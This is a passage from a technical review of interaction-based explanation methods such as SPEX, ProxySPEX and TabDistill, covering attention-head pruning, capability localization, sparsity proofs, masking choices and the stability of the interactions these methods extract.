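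They then fitted a LASSO and ProxySPEX to the same outputs and used each surrogate to choose which heads to keep. A third method, best-of-N, tried 5,000 random sets of the required size and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the 120 questions. Best-of-N needs 5,000 new queries for each size, whereas a surrogate needs only one batch for all sizes. Part of the winning set's score is also probably due to chance, and that part disappears on new questions.

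ProxySPEX had the highest test accuracy in all three layer groups and at all three numbers of retained heads. According to the 2026 overview, pruning with ProxySPEX can make the model more accurate on this task than the unpruned version. The test questions weren't used to choose the heads, so these results test whether the surrogate is useful. But there were only 111 questions. At an accuracy of 75%, the sampling error is about four percentage points, so a lead of three or four questions in any one comparison could easily be chance. A lead in all nine comparisons is better evidence, although they all used the same questions. Those questions cover one subject, so the results also don't show whether the same heads matter for chemistry or law.

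Butler and colleagues also used the squared Fourier coefficients to divide the variance of ProxySPEX's surrogate into effects of single heads, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers. Heads in the early layers contributed mostly independently, but interactions had a much larger share in the later layers, and most of that share came from heads in the same layer. This is more than random pairing would produce, since only about a third of the possible pairs in a group (1,488 of 4,560) lie within one layer.

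Part of the effect may come from the rescaling. Removing one head increases the weight of all the others in its layer, which can create interactions within the layer even if the heads would otherwise act independently. Butler and colleagues rescaled every group in the same way, so the rescaling doesn't readily explain why the interactions grow with depth. It could still inflate them, and repeating the experiment without rescaling would show by how much.

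Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* that interactions are not always worth the extra queries. They looked for the few heads that a model needs for a particular skill. They switched off random sets of heads, measured accuracy on 100 questions, fitted a LASSO with one weight per head and took the five heads whose removal hurt accuracy most. They chose the sets so that each head was off about equally often.

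The paper compares this method with ProxySPEX on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to find the heads. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from switching off the five heads each method chose.

| Method | Heads searched | Evaluations | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 96 | 500 | −41.9 | −61.2 | +4.7 |
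| LASSO, balanced masks | 1,024 | 300 | −41.1 | −61.2 | −1.1 |
| LASSO, balanced masks | 1,024 | 100 | −34.1 | −46.1 | −1.0 |

The LASSO did as well as ProxySPEX with fewer queries, while searching the whole model instead of three layers. Because of limits on computation, ProxySPEX had only 500 queries per group, a tenth of what Butler and colleagues used. But Bair and colleagues ran it on layers 14 to 16, which contain the two heads that matter most for this task, and switching off these two alone lowers GSM8K accuracy by 35 points. The results also vary from run to run. Elsewhere in the paper, the LASSO with 300 evaluations lowers GSM8K accuracy by 52.4 points on average, so a difference of less than one point between the methods is not meaningful.

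The two studies are compatible because they had different goals. If two heads contribute most of the effect and their contributions roughly add up, scoring each head separately is enough to find them. Butler and colleagues instead wanted to remove many heads at once while keeping accuracy high, which depends on which of the remaining heads can compensate for the missing ones.

### Choosing interactions for a readable model

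The fourth application uses interactions to build a new model. A generalized additive model (GAM) predicts an outcome as a sum of curves, one for each feature, which a person can plot and inspect. It can also include terms for combinations of features, but each added term makes the model harder to read, so the choice of combinations matters. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduced TabDistill, which takes these combinations from a larger model in four steps.

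1. Give the data table to TabPFN-2, a neural network that its developers trained on synthetic tables. It reads the rows as context and predicts the outcome for new rows without further training.
2. For each row, run SPEX on the network's prediction, with the columns as features, and compute Faith-Banzhaf scores for sets of up to three columns.
3. Count how often each interaction appears across the rows and keep the most frequent ones.
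4. Fit an explainable boosting machine, a GAM that learns its curves with boosted trees, using those interactions as extra terms.

One query is one prediction by TabPFN-2 for one row with some columns masked. Jia and colleagues allowed 500 queries per row, so a table of 2,000 rows takes a million predictions. Counting appearances in step 3 favours common interactions, so one that matters a great deal for a few rows can lose its place to one that matters slightly for most.

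The TabDistill experiments used 79 datasets, 35 with numerical outcomes and 44 with categorical outcomes, all with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten features. Each dataset therefore has at most 512 possible masks, and 500 queries are enough to try nearly all of them. The experiments don't test SPEX's ability to search a large space, and on these tables one could compute the Fourier coefficients directly.

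Jia and colleagues ranked nine methods on each dataset by the accuracy of the resulting GAM. The main competing methods were FAST, the standard method for choosing pairs in explainable boosting machines, and RuleFit, which takes combinations from a random forest. The table shows average ranks, where lower is better.

| Interactions allowed | TabDistill | FAST | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical outcomes (mean absolute error): 1 | 1.82 | 3.56 | 6.71 |
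| 4 | 3.62 | 4.18 | 5.21 |
| 8 | 4.23 | 4.91 | 4.71 |
| Categories (F1 score): 1 | 2.77 | 3.66 | 4.43 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 3.89 | 4.73 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 3.66 | 3.89 |

With numerical outcomes, TabDistill's lead is largest when the GAM can have only one interaction. With eight, the GAM can include most of the useful interactions, whichever method picks them. On one measure for categorical outcomes, the area under the ROC curve, FAST did slightly better than TabDistill with five or six interactions.

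The ranks probably exaggerate the differences. Seven of the nine methods are versions of TabDistill that use different interaction indices. They are likely to choose similar terms, so a baseline that does slightly worse than one of them will often rank below all seven. Ranks also don't show how much accuracy improved.

Jia and colleagues also checked whether using fewer queries changed which interactions were selected. With 100 queries per row, 60% of the eight selected interactions matched those chosen with 500. The match was 82% with 200 queries, 88% with 300 and 75% with 400. The drop at 400 suggests that some choices are close to ties. TabDistill also did well on 42 datasets when they replaced TabPFN-2 with TabICL, another network for tables, so it doesn't depend on one particular network.

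They predicted the prices of used Fiat 500 cars from 1,538 listings with seven features. When each method supplied ten interactions for a GAM, TabDistill's produced the most accurate model, with an R² of 0.86. TabDistill also found a three-way interaction among longitude, latitude and model type, with prices varying across the map differently for sport and non-sport versions. FAST can't find such an interaction because it considers only pairs, and RuleFit missed it.

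Jia and colleagues used synthetic data to test whether TabPFN learns interactions at all. They generated tables of 8 to 15 binary features, with outcomes that depended on at most three Fourier terms, one of them a constant, plus noise. TabPFN predicted these outcomes better than ridge regression, random forests, nearest neighbours and explainable boosting machines, including when data were scarce or noisy. In a second set of tests, it reproduced the rules of decision trees up to ten levels deep more accurately than an explainable boosting machine did.

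These tests show that TabPFN is a good source of interactions, but they don't check the rest of the procedure. The researchers knew which Fourier terms they had put into each table, so they could have run TabDistill and counted how many it recovered. Without that test, the evidence for the selected interactions is that they improve predictions, but a term that only resembles the true one can also do that. Jia and colleagues warn that TabDistill can pass on spurious interactions from the underlying network, and they suggest using a tree-based intermediate model, like the one in ProxySPEX, to reduce computation on larger tables.

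## Whether the assumptions hold: sparsity, masks and the faithfulness score

SPEX and related methods save queries only if a few coefficients explain most of the model's behaviour. On a short input, researchers can check this directly by querying all 2ⁿ masks, computing every coefficient and counting the large ones. Much of this work comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its results are consistent for about ten features, but the evidence that they extend to several hundred is much weaker.

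### Every interaction among ten words

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, took 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension passages, and chose ten words in each. They ran three language models on all 1,024 masks and counted a Möbius coefficient as large if it exceeded 5% of the largest one. On average, each sentence had about 30 to 50 large coefficients out of 1,024, but the number varied widely between sentences. For OPT-1.3B, the smallest model, the mean was 29 and the standard deviation 52, so some sentences must have had more than 120.

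Later studies add OR terms, which are active if the mask keeps at least one feature of a set. These terms describe redundancy compactly. In the example of three sentences that each state the answer, keeping one or more of them raises the score by 4. One OR term can represent this, but the Möbius expansion needs seven AND terms: +4 for each sentence, −4 for each pair and +4 for the triple. An OR of ten features takes 1,023 AND terms. Ren and colleagues list this kind of redundancy among the cases in which AND terms are not sparse, and give the example of a network that recognizes the sky from any one of many blue patches.

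To find both AND and OR terms, the researchers split each output f(S) into two parts, f(S)/2 + γ(S) and f(S)/2 − γ(S). They compute AND coefficients from the first part with the Möbius formula, and OR coefficients from the second with the same formula after swapping kept and masked features and reversing the sign. They then choose the γ(S) that make the sum of the coefficients' absolute values as small as possible. To remove small noise, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, also let the fit change each output by up to 1% of the difference between the outputs on the intact and fully masked inputs. Their method takes 30 to 50 seconds per input.

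Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, applied this method to image classifiers, language models of up to 14 billion parameters and a network that classifies 3D shapes. The average number of large terms per input ranged from 10 to 79 across models and did not depend much on model size. A surrogate with the 100 largest terms and a constant reached an R² of 0.997 over all masks. This result is not trivial, since the 100 largest Fourier coefficients of a function with ten features and purely random outputs would account for about 43% of its variance.

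| Study | Features masked per input | Masks queried | Large terms per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 10 words | 1,024 | about 30–50 (AND only) |
| Zhang, Ren and Lou | 9 or 10 words, phrases or regions | 512 or 1,024 | 10–79 (AND and OR) |
| Lou and colleagues | 10 words | 1,024 | 50–150 (AND and OR) |

The last row comes from *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which compared the interactions of different language models on the same prompts. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) reports a similar figure, typically no more than 50 terms per input.

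The lists are short partly because of the fitting method. With ten features there are about twice as many AND and OR terms as outputs, so infinitely many sets of weights reproduce the outputs exactly, and the method selects for a sparse one. A short list therefore shows that the model's outputs can be described briefly, but not that the model computes its answer that way. Zhang, Ren and Lou also say that their terms are not the only possible representation.

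### Three conditions for sparsity

Ren and colleagues also prove that sparsity follows from three conditions. Let a(m) be the average output over all masks that keep m features, minus the output for the fully masked input.

1. No interaction involves more than M features.
2. The average a(m) never falls as m grows, so the model becomes more confident on average as it sees more of the input.
3. For some constant p and every m′ ≤ m, a(m′) ≥ (m′/m)ᵖ · a(m). With p = 1.5, for example, a quarter of the words must preserve at least an eighth of the effect.

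These conditions constrain the interactions because a random mask that keeps m of n features contains a given set of k features with probability C(m, k)/C(n, k). If A_k is the sum of all Möbius coefficients of order k, then

a(m) = Σ [C(m, k)/C(n, k)] · A_k, summed over k = 1, …, m.

Limits on the averages therefore limit the sums A_k. Ren and colleagues prove that each A_k grows roughly like nᵖ, with a small correction to the exponent. To get from a sum to a count of large coefficients, they divide |A_k| by the threshold for "large" and by η_k, the share of the order-k effects that remains after positive and negative coefficients cancel.

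In their experiments, the second condition held for 85% to 90% of the sentences. The sentences that failed it had more large coefficients, about 43 to 80 on average, but still less than a tenth of the 1,024 total. The exponent p was around 0.9 to 1.5. Their bound on the number of large coefficients averaged 184 to 293 for the three models, which is several times the true count but well below 1,024. They computed the bound with M = 9, so for ten-word inputs the first condition excluded only the interaction among all ten words.

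The second condition can fail in language. For "never" and "fails", the average output is 0 with neither word, −2 with one and +3 with both, so it falls before it rises. Ren and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that real objects are often partly hidden and a well-trained classifier should cope with this. The argument suits photographs better than sentences, because removing one "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

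Cancellation is the larger gap in the proof. Suppose a function has 100 features, each adding 1, and that half of its 4,950 pairs add 1 and the other half subtract 1. The pairs cancel in every average, so a(m) = m, and all three conditions hold with M = 2 and p = 1. But all 5,050 coefficients for single features and pairs have the same magnitude. In this example η₂ is zero and the bound on the number of pairs is infinite. Ren and colleagues treat this as a separate case and acknowledge that their bound is then much weaker.

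Zhang, Ren and Lou replaced the three conditions with two. They require a(m) to increase with m and its slope to change only gradually, but their bound still contains a factor η for cancellation. On the small inputs they could enumerate, η exceeded 0.1 for 96.6% of inputs in language models, with a mean of 0.38, and for 86.9% in image classifiers, with a mean of 0.25. Computing η requires every coefficient, so nobody can use the bound to certify that a particular input with 100 features is sparse.

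### From ten features to hundreds

Enumerating every mask is practical only for inputs with few features. For image classifiers, Zhang, Ren and Lou divided each image into 25 blocks and called the 2²⁵ masks (33.5 million) computationally intractable. To check their two conditions, they merged the blocks into 13 features, leaving 8,192 masks. If the inputs that took Zhang, Cheng and colleagues 30 to 50 seconds had ten features, an input with 25 features would take 11 to 19 days at the same speed per mask.

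Ten words give 55 single words and pairs, so a count of 50 large terms could mean that the model uses a few special combinations or that it uses nearly every low-order one. The same problem affects the percentages in Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. In this study of 50 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, the largest 3% to 5% of the terms matched the models' outputs on all masks with little error. The example question has nine words and four answer options, which give 16,384 AND and OR terms. Three percent of these is about 490, more than the 377 possible sets of up to three words and options.

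The differences between these possibilities grow quickly as inputs get longer. The table starts from 50 large terms among ten features. Its query counts use the compressed sensing estimate of s · d · log n, with d = 5, a natural logarithm and the constant ignored.

| How the number of large terms grows | Terms for 100 features | Estimated queries |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 50 | 1,150 |
| In proportion to the number of features | 500 | 11,500 |
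| In proportion to the number of pairs | 5,500 | 127,000 |

The estimate assumes parity terms. An AND or OR of five features expands into 32 parity terms, so the true requirement could be higher, even in the first row.

The choice of the ten features makes extrapolation even harder. For images, Zhang, Ren and Lou masked the ten most active blocks and always left the other 15 visible. Lou and colleagues masked ten randomly chosen meaningful words in each prompt. An interaction among five words looks like a pair if only two of them are in the chosen ten. Each measured coefficient is a sum over many interactions with the unmasked background, so adding the counts from separate groups of ten doesn't give a count for the whole text.

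For long inputs, the best evidence comes from testing surrogates on fresh masks, since a short surrogate can predict unseen outputs only if a short description exists. SPEX reached an R² of 0.71 with about 82 coefficients on reviews of more than 1,000 words. That is most of the variation, but well below the 0.997 for ten features. The remaining 29% could come from thousands of tiny effects, interactions among more than five features (SPEX's limit), or large effects that SPEX failed to decode.

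Another of Ren and colleagues' exceptions is judging whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. This task is dense when written in AND terms, but a single parity term describes it. SPEX would still miss that term in a string of more than five bits.

### Half-deleted text

Suppose an input has 400 words and each mask keeps each word independently with probability 1/2. About 95% of masks then keep between 180 and 220 words, and the chance that a mask keeps 360 or more is below 1 in 10⁶³. An R² computed on such masks measures how well the surrogate predicts the model on text with about half its words missing, but the user usually wants to know why the model gave its answer to the complete text.

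The model's output on a masked input depends on what replaces the removed parts. In "Her acting never fails to impress", deleting "never" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Replacing it with a placeholder leaves a gap that a reader might fill with "never" or "often", so the two methods can give "never" different scores. Zhang, Ren and Lou replace the internal features of an image block with a fixed vector, and move the masked parts of a 3D shape to its centre.

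Qin and colleagues point out that masking parts of an image with average or zero values creates uniform grey or black dots, which are themselves information, and that blurring removes fine detail but leaves the coarse shapes. For text, they replace each masked word with a token, preferably the model's token for unknown words and otherwise its padding token, which normally fills out short texts in a batch. They argue that this removes the word's meaning without introducing artificial signals.

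The paper argues this without measuring it, and its list of replacement tokens gives reason for doubt. In many of the Qwen models, the padding token also marks the end of a text. Developers commonly put this marker between unrelated documents in training data, so a masked word may signal to the model that a new document has begun in the middle of the question. Llama-2 models received the unknown-word token and Llama-3 models a reserved token, so some of the differences between model families could come from the choice of token. Running the same prompts with two different tokens and comparing the interactions would show how much that choice matters.

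*Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) defends masking more formally. Once the input and the method of removal are fixed, there are exactly 2ⁿ possible outcomes, so a function of n on-off variables can describe them without simplification. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the outcomes are relevant to the intact text. Tests with readable replacements, such as the synonym test on the trolley problem, are better suited to checking that.

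### How the choice of masks changes the budget

A query budget is meaningful only if the distribution of the masks is also specified. For example, a function of 30 features that equals 1 when all 30 are kept and 0 otherwise has only one nonzero Möbius coefficient, so by that measure it is about as simple as a function can be. But a uniformly random mask has about a 1 in a billion chance of keeping all 30 features, so 10,000 such masks have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including the intact input.

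| How the masks are drawn | Intact inputs expected in 10,000 masks | Masks missing only one given feature |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each feature with probability 0.5 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Keep each feature with probability 0.9 | 424 | 47 |
| Choose the number of kept features uniformly from 0 to 30 | 323 | 11 |

A few hundred queries would be enough to notice the effect with either of the last two designs. Just 31 queries, one for the intact input and one for each of the 30 inputs with a single feature missing, show that the function drops to 0 whenever any one feature is removed.

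The faithfulness score does not detect this failure. The output is 0 for all 10,000 uniform masks, so the fitted surrogate predicts 0 everywhere and makes no errors on fresh uniform masks either. R² is then zero divided by zero. If a few ordinary single-feature effects were added, the score would be close to 1, but the surrogate would still be wrong about the intact input.

Masks that keep most of the input require more queries to learn interactions. The compressed sensing requirement grows in proportion to K, the largest squared value of a rescaled candidate function, which is 1 for parity terms under uniform masks. If each mask keeps a feature with probability 0.9, each feature in an interaction contributes a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9, so K is 81 for pairs and 59,049 for sets of five. K is this large because telling all the subsets of five features apart requires masks that drop several of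 them together, and such masks are rare when most features are kept. The theorem gives a sufficient number of queries, so the actual increase may be smaller, but uniform masks still need the fewest queries to learn interactions of every order up to five. They are, however, poorly suited to learning what happens near the complete input.

A user can at least measure the mismatch with a few hundred extra queries. One query gives the model's output for the intact input, and the rest, on masks that keep 90% of the features, give a second R². If the surrogate fits well on masks that keep 50% of the features but poorly on those that keep 90%, its interactions probably don't explain the original answer.

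### Efficiency and consistency

Zhang, He and colleagues prove that this mismatch is unavoidable for some models, however many queries a method uses. They call an explanation method consistent if it gives the same surrogate for every masked version of the input, and efficient if the surrogate's value always equals the model's output on the version it explains. Their theorem states that if the permitted surrogates are simpler than the models, there is always some model for which no method can have both properties. A method with both would give a single surrogate that matches the model on every version, so the surrogate would be identical to the model. This is impossible when the model is outside the permitted class.

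The two-word example illustrates the trade-off. Shapley values are efficient, since they give "never" and "fails" +1.5 each for the full phrase, which adds up to the model's +3. But they aren't consistent, because masking "fails" changes the value of "never" to −2. The best linear surrogate is consistent, since it uses −1.75 plus 1.5 per kept word for every mask, but it predicts +1.25 for the full phrase instead of +3.

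One could also use two linear rules, one for texts that keep "fails" and one for texts that don't. Keeping "never" adds 5 under the first rule and subtracts 2 under the second. Each rule is exact where it applies, but the effect of "never" differs by 7 between them, which is the Möbius coefficient of the pair. Zhang, He and colleagues prove more generally that if separate surrogates cover separate groups of masks, their total error plus their total distance from the average surrogate is at least the error of using the average surrogate alone.

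Adding the pair's term to the linear surrogate makes it both consistent and efficient in this example, because the permitted class then contains the model. For 100 features, a class that contains every model would need 2¹⁰⁰ terms, too many for anyone to read. But the theorem implies only that both properties are unattainable for at least one model. If the model is sparse, meaning it has few interactions, a short surrogate can come close to having both, so the trade-off is mild.

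For models that are not sparse, Zhang, He and colleagues propose a weaker goal called truthfulness. The user chooses which terms count as readable, such as all single features and pairs, and a truthful surrogate has the model's exact Fourier coefficients for those terms. The surrogate then differs from the model because of real higher-order effects, not estimation error. Zhang, He and colleagues estimate the coefficients with Harmonica, an existing algorithm that runs a LASSO over parity terms on uniform masks. Kang and colleagues recommend the same regression for short inputs and low orders.

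They also argue that explaining the model on all masks is unnecessary in practice, and that error should be measured on masks near the original input. Their own versions of Harmonica fit surrogates to these nearby masks and allow a little inconsistency. On data that included film reviews and photographs, they report errors 31.8 times lower than those of other methods in the most favourable comparison. By this standard, the R² that the SPEX and ProxySPEX papers report would be the wrong main score for a user with one document and one answer to explain.

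### Reading a list of a hundred interactions

Even an accurate surrogate can be hard to interpret. If it has 100 AND terms of three words each, drawn from a text of 30 words, each word appears in ten terms on average. The reader then has to add about ten coefficients to find the effect of removing one word. Reading one term alone can mislead. For example, the word "never" has a coefficient of −2 on its own, but removing it lowers the score by 5.

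Many interactions may not be worth finding. When Lou and colleagues extracted interactions from two language models for the same prompt and the same next word, the models shared 2 to 22 interactions, and another 58 to 78 appeared in only one of them. The shared interactions involved fewer words and had stronger effects, while the others largely cancelled each other out. Among the more advanced models, shared interactions accounted for 61% to 77% of the score by the study's measure. They chose next words that both models ranked highly, which probably raised the agreement.

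Zhang, Ren and Lou found a similar pattern in two image classifiers trained on separate halves of the same dataset. The second classifier shared more than 70% of the first one's single-feature effects, but only 33% of its sixth-order effects. Noise may explain part of the difference, as in the comparison by Chen and colleagues. Either way, readers have more reason to trust the short interactions than the long ones.

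Qin and colleagues found that the lists are also unstable. They changed only the format of multiple-choice prompts, for example by writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers", and compared the large interactions among the words of the question and options. In their case studies, 60% to 80% of these interactions reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half, even though the model's answer stayed the same. Across the full set of questions, when the answer changed, about half of the interactions reversed sign and only 3% to 7% kept a similar size and sign.

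The summary measure runs from 0 for an unchanged interaction to 2 for one that reverses or vanishes. The most stable of the 50 models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, averaged 1.27, which is the score of an interaction that grows about 4.5-fold. Low-order interactions were more stable than high-order ones. Interactions were also more stable in larger models and instruction-tuned models, and adding one worked example to the prompt improved stability considerably.

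Some of this instability may come from the extraction. Many combinations of AND and OR terms fit the same outputs, so a small change in the outputs could move weight from one combination to another while the model's behaviour barely changes. Each function has only one set of Möbius or Fourier coefficients, so repeating the comparison with either would separate instability in the extraction from instability in the model. Until someone does this, a user who finds a surprising interaction should rerun the analysis on a lightly reformatted prompt before acting on it.

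A fixed vocabulary of interactions would make lists easier to use. Zhang, Ren and Lou divided faces into nine parts, such as the nose and the left eye, and collected the 100 most frequent interactions from 50 photographs of people with glasses. These covered 83% of the large interactions in a typical photograph. For 3D models of motorbikes, 100 interactions covered 69%. People who inspect the same kind of image every day could learn the list once. Documents have no fixed parts, so each new text would need its own list.

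The SPEX and ProxySPEX experiments measured how well a surrogate predicts the model, not how well a person can predict the model after reading the surrogate. An experimenter could test this by giving some people single-feature scores and others a list of interactions, then asking both groups what the model will answer when particular sentences are removed. The experiment should also vary the length of the list, because the hundredth interaction may raise R² slightly and still make the explanation harder to use.
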